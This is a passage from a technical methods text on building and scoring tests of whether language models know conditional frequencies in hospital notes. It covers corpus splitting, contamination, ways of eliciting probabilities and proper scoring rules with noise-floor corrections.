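The remedy is to divide the corpus in two, assign pairs to strata using one half, and take the reference frequencies for scoring from the other. In the example, each pair now has a support of 25 in each half. Because each half has less data, more pairs will have high frequencies by chance, with about 132 of the 10,000 reaching at least 0.10 in the selection half. In the scoring half, those pairs have an average frequency of 0.02, so a stated probability of 0.02 is right on average. The stratum still includes pairs whose underlying frequencies are below its range, so the tester should report its mean frequency from the scoring half. More support also solves this problem. With 200 notes in each half, practically none of the 10,000 pairs would reach 0.10 in the selection half.

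The halves must be independent for this to work. If a patient's notes are in both, a passage pasted from one note to another raises the count in both, so the two halves share the same chance error. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which labels grievances in online posts, keeps all sentences from one post in the same partition. Similarly, all of a patient's hospital notes should go in the same half. Even then, splitting removes only the effect of chance, and a synonym that the search misses will be missed in both halves.

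Splitting the data means each estimate uses only half of it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers the same problem in randomised experiments, describes a way to recover some of the loss by swapping the roles of the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results.

### Published answers

A model asked what share of Americans have diabetes may simply recall a published figure. A correct answer is then little evidence of how the model would do on pairs that nobody has tabulated. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct numbers, but it does matter to someone testing whether a model has learned frequencies from ordinary text. The large tables of hospital counts are a risky source of items for that test because they are free to download and may be in the model's training data.

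Plečko and colleagues faced this problem in their benchmark of American population statistics. Detailed figures for three of the four datasets on which models did best are on public websites. To look for memorisation, the researchers checked whether models did better on questions with wording that seemed familiar to them, and found no relation. This suggests that the models hadn't memorised the questions, but they could still have learned the answers from a source such as a table of arrest statistics.

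Items are safer to use when their answers are unlikely to have been published. Renda and colleagues filter public datasets by up to three randomly chosen attributes, which produces groups such as adults with diabetes and high cholesterol who take medication for depression. Someone may have published the average weight of diabetics, but probably not of that group. A tester can also use text newer than the model, as *Beyond Facts* (2026) does with YouTube comments on films and music released after the model's knowledge cutoff. It puts the comments in the prompt, so it tests reading rather than knowledge, but the same precaution works when the corpus is left out of the prompt. If some items with published answers are unavoidable, the tester can mark them and score them separately.

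### Pairs where the condition makes little difference

If B is about as common with A as without it, a model can ignore A and still be right. Finlayson and colleagues measure how much A changes the probability of B by the lift, P(B|A)/P(B). A lift of 1 means that A makes no difference. In the invented archive, the lift is 0.15/0.09 = 1.67.

Pairs where A barely changes the probability of B can make up too much of a test, especially if the tester picks pairs with high co-occurrence counts. The drug that Ta and colleagues found most often in patients with atrial fibrillation was Tylenol, an ordinary painkiller, because 11 per cent of all patients had taken it. Renda and colleagues drop statistics that the added attributes barely change. A frequency test still needs some such pairs, so the tester can divide each stratum into pairs where A matters and pairs where it doesn't, and draw from both.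 The lift is a poor guide for common targets, since a target in 60 per cent of the notes can't have a lift above 1.67. The difference P(B|A) − P(B) works better for these targets. The tester should calculate either measure from the selection half, for the same reason as with the strata.

### Shared conditions and the size of the test

One condition can supply hundreds of items, but they are not hundreds of independent tests. If a model has a wrong idea of what kind of patient has A, it will probably be wrong about many targets at once. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

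1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of items per condition and ρ is the correlation between errors on items that share one. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.2, 500 items on 25 conditions are worth about 104 independent ones, while 500 items on 250 conditions are worth about 417.

The loss can be larger in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of the score was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. The bootstrap in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can allow for such grouping by resampling whole groups of items instead of single items. This method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites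 about 50 as the usual minimum for standard errors of this kind.

Items can share a target as well as a condition, so grouping by condition alone misses some of the dependence between them. Trade data have the same problem because the figures for the US and Britain and for the US and France both depend on the US. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) shows that treating such pairs as independent understates the uncertainty when they are positively correlated. A rough safeguard is to compute the standard error grouped by condition, then grouped by target, and report the larger. Near-duplicate concepts add to the problem. In the New York data, "type 2 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes without complication" are separate concepts, and hospital staff switched from one to the other when the coding system changed.

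The number of items needed depends on the precision the tester wants. If errors within a stratum have a standard deviation of 0.10, estimating their mean to within ±0.02 takes 96 independent items, or 115 with a design effect of 1.2. With that design effect, ten strata need over a thousand items. Existing tests are often smaller. Renda and colleagues used 178 statistics, and Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases per dataset. Two hundred independent items split evenly across ten strata would give a margin of about ±0.044 in each.

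Comparing two models takes fewer items if both answer the same ones, as Miller recommends, because the error they share cancels out. With the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, about 200 shared items are enough to detect a difference of 0.02 with 80 per cent probability. With separate items, each model would need about 390.

### Trivial predictors

An average error of 0.07 means little until the tester knows what a predictor without knowledge would score on the same items. Three such predictors are cheap to compute:

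- The base rate predictor answers P(B) for every item, counted in the selection half. It knows how common each target is but ignores the condition.
- The constant predictor gives the same answer every time. For a fair comparison the constant should be the best available one, which for absolute errors is the median frequency of the items in the selection half.
- The uniform predictor spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. With two outcomes, B mentioned or not, it always answers 0.5.

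For the pair in the archive, the model answered 0.40, which missed by 0.25. Only the uniform predictor does worse, missing by 0.35. A constant answer of 0.01 misses by 0.14, and the base rate misses by even less.

The choice of predictor can determine whether a model seems to know anything. Plečko and colleagues gave a score of zero to the uniform predictor or, for yes-or-no outcomes, to a fixed answer of 0 or 1 if that did better. Models scored above zero on this scale, but the base rate predictor averaged 46 points out of 100. The researchers note that if they had used it as the zero point, all their models would have scored close to 0. However, the base rate predictor has an advantage because it uses counts that the model has never seen. A tester can remove this advantage by also asking the model for P(B) and checking whether its P(B|A) answers are any closer to the reference P(B|A) than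 its P(B) answers are.

Renda and colleagues add a more demanding comparison, an estimate from five random records of the group in question. For the archive, this would mean reading five random notes that mention A. If x of the five also mention B, the estimate under their flat prior is (x + 1)/7. The average error of this method is about 0.11.

### The procedure

The cap in the pseudocode below limits how many items one condition can contribute to a stratum. The cap changes an item's chance of being selected, so the item's weight also accounts for it.

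```
split the corpus into S (selection) and R (scoring), keeping patients whole

for each ordered pair (A, B):
    nS, nR = notes with A in S, notes with A in R
    if nS < minimum or nR < minimum: skip the pair
    fS   = (notes in S with A and B) / nS
    base = (notes in S with B) / (all notes in S)
    stratum = (range of fS, range of fS - base)

for each stratum:
    for each condition A with k pairs in the stratum:
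        keep min(k, cap) of them at random
    M = number of pairs kept in the stratum
    draw m = min(M, items wanted) of them at random
    weight of an item = k / min(k, cap) * M / m

for each item:
    mark it if the answer is in print
    reference = (notes in R with A and B) / nR
    compare with reference: model's answer, base, constant, 0.5

report errors by stratum, and weighted over all pairs
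standard error: resample whole conditions, then whole targets; use the larger
```

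## Getting a probability out of the model

Once the items and their reference frequencies are ready, the tester asks the model for its estimates. There are five common ways to do this, and the table shows each one applied to notes from the invented archive that mention condition A.

| Method | What the tester asks | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | Out of 10,000 such notes, how many also mention B? | "1500" |
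| Verbal scale | How likely is such a note to mention B? Choose one of these seven phrases. | "Unlikely" |
| Token probabilities | Does this note mention B, yes or no? | The probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" |
| Repeated samples | The same yes-or-no question, 100 times | The share of "yes" answers |
| Listed candidates | Which of these conditions does the note mention? Divide 100 per cent among them. | A percentage for each condition |

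### Naming the event and the population

"How likely is B given A?" could be a question about patients or about notes, and about one illness or a lifetime. The prompts that Saley and colleagues wrote for their diagnostic system show how much a question has to settle. For each disease and symptom, they ask for the probability that a typical adult with the disease has the symptom and would confirm it if asked. They add several rules:

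- The event is having the symptom, whether or not the patient would bring it up unprompted.
- The period is the current episode of the disease, not the patient's lifetime.
- The population is adult patients in general, across the usual clinical settings.
- If the name of the disease is broad, the estimate should average over its common subtypes according to how frequent they are.
- The answer is a whole number from 0 to 100, with 0 and 100 reserved for symptoms that are practically never or practically always present.

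Their prompt for the probability of a disease given a risk factor also defines the risk factor. "Recent surgery", for example, means surgery within the period that matters for that disease. The prompt tells the model to average over the ages, sexes and other illnesses typical of people with the risk factor.

A question tested against the archive must be just as precise, but it should ask about mentions in notes, for example: "Consider notes written about adult inpatients at an American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2020. Out of every 10,000 notes that mention A, how many also mention B anywhere, including notes that rule B out?"

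A model may ignore distinctions in wording, such as whether a question is about patients or notes. To test this, the tester can ask both versions of the question for a few dozen items. If the two answers always match, the careful wording probably had no effect.

The unit of the answer matters for rare events. For the prevalence of a disease, Saley and colleagues ask for cases per million adults and tell the model not to return zero merely because a disease is rare. Their symptom prompt allows only whole percentages, so a probability of 0.002 must be rounded to 0 or 0.01. This rounding matters little for common symptoms, but it would erase most of the differences between pairs drawn at random from a corpus, where most frequencies are below 0.01.

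### A number in words

Asking for a number is the simplest method and works with any model that can answer a question. The reply is already a stated probability, though it is often so round that its precision is doubtful. An answer of exactly zero causes a problem because it has no logarithm. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) replaces zeros with one in a million. The logarithm can then be computed, but if the true frequency is 0.002, the model's zero counts as an error by a factor of 2,000. Testers who use logarithms should therefore report how many answers were zero.

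Answers also vary when the tester repeats the question. Woodrow and Piech asked GPT-5.2 how often people who hear one word, such as "shove", respond with another, such as "push". They asked ten times for each of 50 word pairs. For a typical pair, the standard deviation of the ten answers was about 35 per cent of their mean.

Averaging the model's ten answers hardly improved their agreement with the human frequencies. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was about 0.43 for a single run and 0.44 for the average of all ten. The runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other, so the model was making much the same errors each time, and averaging only removes errors that differ from run to run. Showing the model three or eight worked examples brought no consistent improvement either, though with 80 pairs per dataset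 a small gain would have been hard to detect.

### Words for probabilities

On a verbal scale, the model picks a phrase such as "unlikely" and the tester converts it to a number. Kesmen and colleagues argue that language models are good at ordering likelihoods but poor at putting exact numbers on them. Their diagnostic system uses five such labels to record how sure a patient sounds in a remark like "I think I had a fever". Five labels are enough for that purpose but too few for a frequency test, where the model would probably describe both 0.002 and 0.02 as "very unlikely".

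Converting a phrase such as "unlikely" into a probability requires an agreed meaning for the phrase. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate each of eleven expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with norms pooled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers to most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people, who disagree widely about this word.

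Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a random number, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stands for. GPT-5.5 did best, and its answers were off from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse than that.

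Some of this error is unavoidable. With k evenly spaced phrases, even a perfectly consistent model is off by 25/k points on average if the numbers are spread evenly over the scale. For seven phrases this is 3.6 points, or 0.036 as a probability, which is larger than most frequencies in a corpus.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how models turn numerical probabilities into phrases. They gave nine models 100 risk estimates at a time, for events such as floods or cancer, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their calibration score is close to 1 if a model uses the whole scale and its stronger phrases always go with higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, the next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others scored less than 0.70.

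This score measures only order, so a model could do well on it even if all its phrases were too strong. A separate check compared the phrases with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, while most of the other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41. Telling the models the most likely value, so that they didn't have to work it out from the estimates, did not improve the results. The errors therefore came from choosing the phrase, and a verbal scale would add them even to a perfect estimate.

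A fixed correction probably won't solve the problem. If a model means a higher number by "unlikely" than people do, a tester who converts its phrases by human norms will get figures that are too low. But the models in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment tended to choose phrases that were too strong, which would make the figures too high. Most of those models were small, so the direction of the error may depend on the model. The tester would have to measure the error for each model, and asking for a number is easier.

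### Token probabilities

The tester can ask a yes-or-no question and divide the token probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", as Plečko and colleagues did with their question about marijuana. Variants such as "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space are separate tokens, so the tester has to add up their probabilities. If the answer is several tokens long, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, as Dixon sets out. A long disease name can therefore score lower than a short one just because it has more tokens.

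The division can also hide how little probability the model gave the valid answers. In the example given for that question, the two answers had probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.03, so the estimate was based on just 4 per cent of the model's probability. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, therefore also report the total probability on the valid answers. They suggest that this total should be above roughly 0.75 before anyone draws strong conclusions from how the model divides it.

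Even when the probabilities of the possible answers had a high total, models usually divided that total wrongly among the answers. Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models on many such problems. In one, the model has to complete a sentence with the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 per cent, when the right figure is just over 50. On problems with two options, all twelve models did worse than a rule that always gives 70 per cent to the more numerous option.

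The order of the options mattered too. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 problems, whatever the numbers. When white came first, it nearly always favoured whichever colour was more numerous. Testers using this method should ask each question in both orders and report the difference.

Later models have the same fault. Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), found that GPT-5.2 always chose the larger number. The method is also becoming harder to use because many recent reasoning models don't provide token probabilities, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provide them only with reasoning switched off.

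The marble problems contain all the information needed for the right answer. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) set a harder task that depends on medical knowledge. They gave two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the age, vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. The models had to estimate the probability that each patient had each of three conditions: sepsis (43 per cent of the patients had it), arrhythmia (16 per cent) and congestive heart failure (11 per cent). The researchers compared the models' token probabilities for "yes" and "no" with a percentage the models stated.

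Neither method could distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. A standard measure of this is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent, while token probabilities averaged 49.9 per cent and stated percentages 50.9 per cent. The token probabilities barely varied, with every estimate between 0.323 and 0.337.

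The token probabilities had a low calibration error for sepsis only because they were almost constant at about a third, which was fairly close to the actual rate of 43 per cent. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between estimates and outcomes over groups of patients with similar estimates, was 0.07, compared with 0.09 for a conventional classifier trained on the patients' records. For heart failure, which was much rarer, the error rose to 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama.

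The stated percentages had even larger errors for heart failure, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut Llama's error to 0.01, which suggests that the model was responding more to the form of the prompt than to the patient. Both models are old, and predicting one patient's diagnosis from laboratory values is a different task from estimating a frequency in a population. The study is therefore weak evidence about which method suits a frequency test, though it is better evidence that a tester should try several wordings before trusting either method.

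### The share of repeated samples

If a model's token probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. For a one-word answer at the standard settings, the share of "yes" answers is an estimate of the token probability, so it has the same faults, plus sampling error. With 100 calls, the estimate of a true share of 0.15 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. A true share of 0.002 would produce only about two "yes" answers in 1,000 calls.

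The greater problem is that the answers hardly vary. In the survey experiment of Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered the same question 50 times as an American with a given age, income and other traits. In 57 per cent of cases all 50 answers were identical. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, cannot fix this. On some simple test distributions, the model's odds in favour of its most likely answer were more than a million to one. Recovering a 70/30 split from that would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

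*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested this on a larger scale by asking eleven models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. When a model produced all 1,000 numbers in one reply, with its earlier numbers in context, the best model passed on 40 per cent of the distributions and the median model on 7 per cent. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures for Gemini 3.0 Pro, even though the models' written reasoning about the target distribution was correct.

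Changing the prompt between calls helps somewhat. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona, the average distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 they got by asking the model directly for the distribution. Asking directly had a smaller error than sampling even on the 25 questions where the model's description of the distribution was least accurate (0.34 against 0.49).

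Models built to imitate human behaviour are an exception. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), one such model, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it to describe the distribution. Most general-purpose models did better when asked to describe it.

### Choosing from a list

Comparing several possibilities may be easier than estimating the probability of one, so a tester could list some candidates and ask the model to divide 100 per cent among them. Woodrow and Piech show that this method inflates the estimates, and propose a simple remedy.

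Let S be the list and let s be the total probability, given A, of all the candidates on it:

s = Σ P(B′|A), summed over every B′ in S.

The model has to make its answers add up to one, although the true probabilities add up only to s. If it keeps them in proportion, its answer for B will be

P(B|A) / s.

A closed list divides each response's probability by s, the total probability of the listed responses. If a response off the list is possible, s is less than one and the result is too high. Suppose people who hear a certain word give one of five listed responses with probabilities of 0.12, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and some other response the remaining 80 per cent of the time. Then s is 0.20, and the closed list turns 0.12 into 0.60.

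Adding an option called OTHER for everything not on the list fixes this. Its probability is 1 − s, so the probabilities now add up to s + (1 − s) = 1 and need no rescaling. The right answer for the first response is therefore 0.12 again.

Inflation can also put items in the wrong order, because s differs from list to list. Suppose a response to a second word has a probability of 0.30 and its list covers 90 per cent of what people say. The closed list raises its probability only to 0.30/0.90 = 0.33, so the response with a probability of 0.12 now appears almost twice as likely as this one.

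The tester can also ask which candidate on a closed list is the real response, when the rest are distractors drawn according to their base rates. The probability that candidate i is real and the others are distractors is proportional to P(Bᵢ|A) times the product of the others' base rates. This equals the candidate's lift, P(Bᵢ|A)/P(Bᵢ), times the product of all the base rates on the list, which is the same for every candidate and cancels. The correct answer for each candidate is therefore its lift divided by the sum of the lifts, which gives rare responses a higher probability than conditional probability alone would. The tester can use these answers to rank the candidates on one list by lift, but can't compare them across lists.

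Woodrow and Piech tested the OTHER option, the core of their PromptNCE method, on three collections of human judgements:

- Words, in which people say the first word that comes to mind after a cue. There are 10,469 possible responses.
- GoEmotions, in which three to five raters label the emotions in a Reddit comment, with 28 to choose from.
- ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

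They used 500 pairs from each, separate from the 200 they used to develop the prompts. Each list had five candidates, except in ChaosNLI, where it had all three. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimated and the human conditional probabilities. The estimates come from Claude Sonnet 4 in every row except the last, which uses the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B.

| | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
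|---|---|---|---|
| List with OTHER (PromptNCE) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Closed list | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Direct question | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The pattern fits the derivation. OTHER helps most on Words, where the five candidates are a tiny part of the possible responses. The two kinds of list do equally well on ChaosNLI, where the list is already complete. The gain on GoEmotions is no larger than the uncertainty, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. Token probabilities also do surprisingly well on Words, where the event is a word that someone says next, which is close to what a language model learns to predict.

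These are rank correlations, so they don't show whether the probabilities are right. A model that doubled every frequency would still score 1. Every list also contained the response in question, with the other options drawn at random. After "shove", "push" is the obvious choice from a list where the other four words are unrelated, which may partly explain why the closed list did so badly on Words.

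The method assumes that exactly one option can be true. This holds for the first word someone says, but a hospital note can mention many conditions. If 60 per cent of the notes with A mention fever, 50 per cent a cough and 15 per cent B, the total is 125 per cent. Scaling the figures to total 100 would lower B to 12 per cent, and adding an OTHER option would lower it further. GoEmotions has the same problem, because raters could select several emotions but the closed-list prompt required the model to choose exactly one. For the archive, it is safer to ask about each target separately, because exactly one of "mentions B" and "doesn't mention B" is true of any note.

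### Base rates and recalibration

Woodrow and Piech needed the conditional probability to calculate pointwise mutual information, a measure of association. This is the logarithm of the lift, log P(B|A) − log P(B), so the model also has to estimate the base rate, P(B). Its base-rate estimates limited performance on two of the three datasets. When they replaced these estimates with counted base rates and kept the model's conditional probabilities, the rank correlation for the whole measure rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on Words and from 0.57 to 0.65 on GoEmotions, but barely changed on ChaosNLI.

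The measure partly explains this. In Words, the logarithm of the base rate varies almost four times as much between pairs as the logarithm of the conditional probability, and the counted base rates alone give a correlation of 0.86. A test that scores only P(B|A) avoids this problem, but the problem returns if the tester also asks the model for P(B), which a fair comparison with the base rate predictor requires. The model may know how common a word is in general but not in one particular dataset, so the question about P(B) has to describe the population just as carefully.

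The researchers also tried to correct the estimates with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls from the model's estimates to the reference values. If the reference frequency averages 0.15 when the model answers about 0.40, for example, the curve replaces 0.40 with 0.15. They fitted the curves on the 200 development pairs and applied them to the other 500, using lists of 25 candidates. For PromptNCE, the correlation for the whole measure rose from 0.47 to 0.67 on GoEmotions and from 0.69 to 0.76 on Words, but did not rise on ChaosNLI. The correction could change the order of the pairs because the measure is the difference between two estimates, each with its own curve.

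A recalibration curve that never falls cannot reverse the order of estimates within a single set. If a model gives 0.40 to an item with a frequency of 0.05 and 0.20 to an item with a frequency of 0.25, the first estimate will still be at least as high as the second after recalibration. Recalibration can therefore correct estimates that are all too high or all too low, but not estimates that rank the items in the wrong order. A tester who recalibrates should fit the curve on items outside the test and also report the uncorrected errors, since ordinary users will get the uncorrected answers.

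## Measuring error when the reference is itself an estimate

The tester now has two numbers for each item, the stated probability q and the reference frequency f. There are several ways to combine the gaps between them into a single score, and the choice can change which of two models scores better. Here are five invented items and the answers of two invented models, X and Y. For now, we treat the reference frequencies as exact.

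| Reference frequency | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The usual measures are:

- Mean absolute error, the average of |q − f|.
- Root-mean-square error, the square root of the average of (q − f)².
- Mean log-odds error, the average of |ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(f/(1 − f))|.
- Rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(N³ − N), where N is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's rank among the answers and its rank among the references.
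- Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)).

| Measure | Question it answers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | How far off is an answer on average? | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Root-mean-square error | How far off, if large misses count extra? | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Mean log-odds error | By what factor are the odds wrong? | 0.76 | 0.32 |
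| Rank correlation | Are the items in the right order? | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How much worse than f does q predict single notes? | 0.027 | 0.023 |

Model X is better on absolute error and rank correlation, and Model Y is better on the other three measures. On the first item, X's answer is ten times too high. This accounts for only 0.009 (3 per cent) of its total absolute error of 0.269, but 61 per cent of its total log-odds error. Nearly all of X's squared error comes from its miss of 0.25 on the last item. Y's rank correlation is lower only because Y swaps the third and fourth items.

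Absolute error suits someone who will read the numbers as percentages. Log-odds error suits a diagnostic program that multiplies probabilities together, because one factor that is ten times too high makes the odds of the disease ten times too high. A tester who expects both uses should report both errors.

Some questions, such as which word someone says first after a cue, have more than two possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For these questions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/qᵢ) over all the options. The total variation distance, ½ Σ |fᵢ − qᵢ|, is simpler. It is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match, and with only two options it equals the absolute error. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) gives an example from a survey about paying bills.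 Americans in general answered "a lot", "a little" and "not at all" worried in the proportions 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26, while those earning at least $100,000 answered 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45. The total variation distance between the two groups is (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19)/2 = 0.22.

### The noise floor

In practice f is an estimate of an underlying probability p, based on n notes, so even a model that states p exactly will usually miss f. To see by how much, split the gap in two and square it:

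(q − f)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)(f − p) + (f − p)².

Over many possible samples of n notes, f averages p, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages the variance of a proportion, p(1 − p)/n. The expected squared gap is therefore

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The first part is the model's error and the second is the noise floor. For p = 0.3, a perfect model has a root-mean-square gap of √(0.21/20) = 0.10 with 20 notes and 0.023 with 400. (Setting the floor equal to a model's own squared error and solving for n expresses the model's accuracy as a number of notes.)

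The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate the floor from f. Dividing f(1 − f) by n gives slightly too little, because f(1 − f) averages only (n − 1)/n times p(1 − p). Dividing by n − 1 corrects for this, so the estimate of the squared error is

(q − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) prove that this correction is right on average for any n of at least 2. In their work, several experts label the same medical image, and f is the share who choose a given diagnosis. When they simulated labels with a perfect predictor, the raw squared gaps were well above zero, while the corrected gaps were close to zero even with two labels per case.

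For 3 notes out of 20, the correction is 0.1275/19 = 0.0067. If the model answers 0.30, its squared error falls from 0.0225 to 0.0158. If it answers 0.15, its corrected squared error is −0.0067. A negative squared error makes no sense for one item, but the tester should keep it, because the correction is only meant to make the average over many items right, and replacing negative values with zero would bring the bias back. Items with no co-occurrences get no correction, and other items make up for this by getting corrections that are larger than necessary. Dropping items because their count is zero would upset this balance.

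Copied notes raise the floor, just as they widen the interval for a single frequency. With four identical notes per patient, the floor is four times as high as the formula gives. One remedy is to split the scoring data by patient into two halves, compute the frequencies f₁ and f₂, and average the product (q − f₁)(q − f₂). Because the errors of the two halves are independent, they cancel on average and leave (q − p)², however much copying there is within each half.

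All this assumes that the model's answers don't depend on the chance errors in the counts. A model that has memorised the table of counts can have a raw gap below the floor, so a gap well below it is a reason to suspect that the model has seen the answers. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from putting a distribution in the prompt and asking models to draw samples from it. The samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the distribution more closely than those from an ordinary random number generator, which suggests that they were not behaving like independent random draws.

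### Noise in absolute errors and correlations

Absolute error has a floor too, but no exact correction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive an approximate floor for total variation distance,

½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Even a model that states the true probabilities will show some error, because the reference frequencies come from a sample. Measured as total variation distance, this error averages about 0.15 for four equally likely options with 20 respondents, and 0.07 with 100. For a yes-or-no item with p = 0.3 and 20 notes, it averages 0.08. Subtracting this average from the observed error overcorrects when the model's error is large. If a model is wrong by 0.30 and the reference has a standard error of 0.10, the noise raises the gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average gap stays at 0.30. Subtracting 0.08 would give 0.22. It is better to correct squared errors, because sampling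 noise adds its variance to the average squared error whatever the size of the model's error. The tester can subtract that variance and then take the square root.

Ignoring the floor can produce false findings about rare groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight models to predict how Americans with different combinations of traits had answered survey questions. The rarest combinations, such as Republican atheists, seemed the hardest to predict, but these groups had few respondents. About 0.10 of the 0.28 error for Republican atheists was expected noise, and the remaining 0.18 was below the average for typical groups. The subtraction overcorrects, so this alone would be weak evidence, but the pattern also disappeared without any correction among groups with at least 100 respondents. Rare conditions in a corpus have the same problem because they have the least support.

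Noise also lowers correlations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with survey averages from many societies. To find the highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach, it splits the respondents in half and correlates the two sets of averages. Suppose the correlation r between halves is 0.68. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives 0.81 for the full sample, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.90, which was also the average ceiling in the study. A model with an observed correlation of 0.72 would then have a corrected correlation of 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. For rank correlations, the correction is only approximate.

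### The Brier score

The tester can also score an answer against individual notes. Let y be 1 if a note that mentions A also mentions B, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of (q − y)² over the notes is the Brier score, and for one item it equals

(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

In the archive, the model answered 0.40 when the frequency was 0.15. Its squared error is 0.36 on each of the 60 notes that mention B and 0.16 on each of the other 340, for an average of 0.19. The formula gives the same result: 0.0625 + 0.1275 = 0.19. The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so for any one item the Brier score and the squared gap rank models in the same order.

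Its absolute level is harder to interpret. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that perfect predictions can score close to 0.25 when the event happens about half the time. A model that states 0.10 for a frequency of 0.001 scores 0.011, which looks far better although the answer is a hundred times too high. Brier scores from test sets with different frequencies are therefore not comparable. (Some authors also add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score.)

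*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that meteorologists divide the score differently, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score for giving every item the overall average. Discrimination is how much that score would improve if each distinct answer were replaced with the mean frequency of the items that received it. Suppose the earlier pair of items, with frequencies of 0.05 and 0.25, have equal support. The model that answers 0.15 for both is calibrated but has no discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.1275. The correct answers have a discrimination of 0.01, so they score 0.1175, though the expected calibration error is zero in both cases.

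### Why the true frequency should score best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score and any other answer gives a worse one. The Brier score qualifies because its expected value, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), is lowest only at q = p. So does the logarithmic score, which is −ln q for a note that mentions B and −ln(1 − q) for one that doesn't. Its expected value is

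−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = p. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Absolute error on individual notes is not a proper scoring rule. If the true frequency is p and the model states q, the expected error is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. For the archive, where p is 0.15, an answer of 0 would have an expected error of 0.15, and the correct answer would have an expected error of 0.255.

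Mean absolute error can reward models for rounding small probabilities down to zero. Using counted frequencies instead of single notes mostly avoids this, but not when there are few notes to count. Suppose the true probability is 0.02 and there are 20 notes. The count will be zero in about two samples out of three. The expected absolute error is 0.020 for a model that answers 0 and 0.027 for a model that correctly answers 0.02. A test that ranks models by mean absolute error on rare pairs with few notes will therefore favour those that round down to zero.

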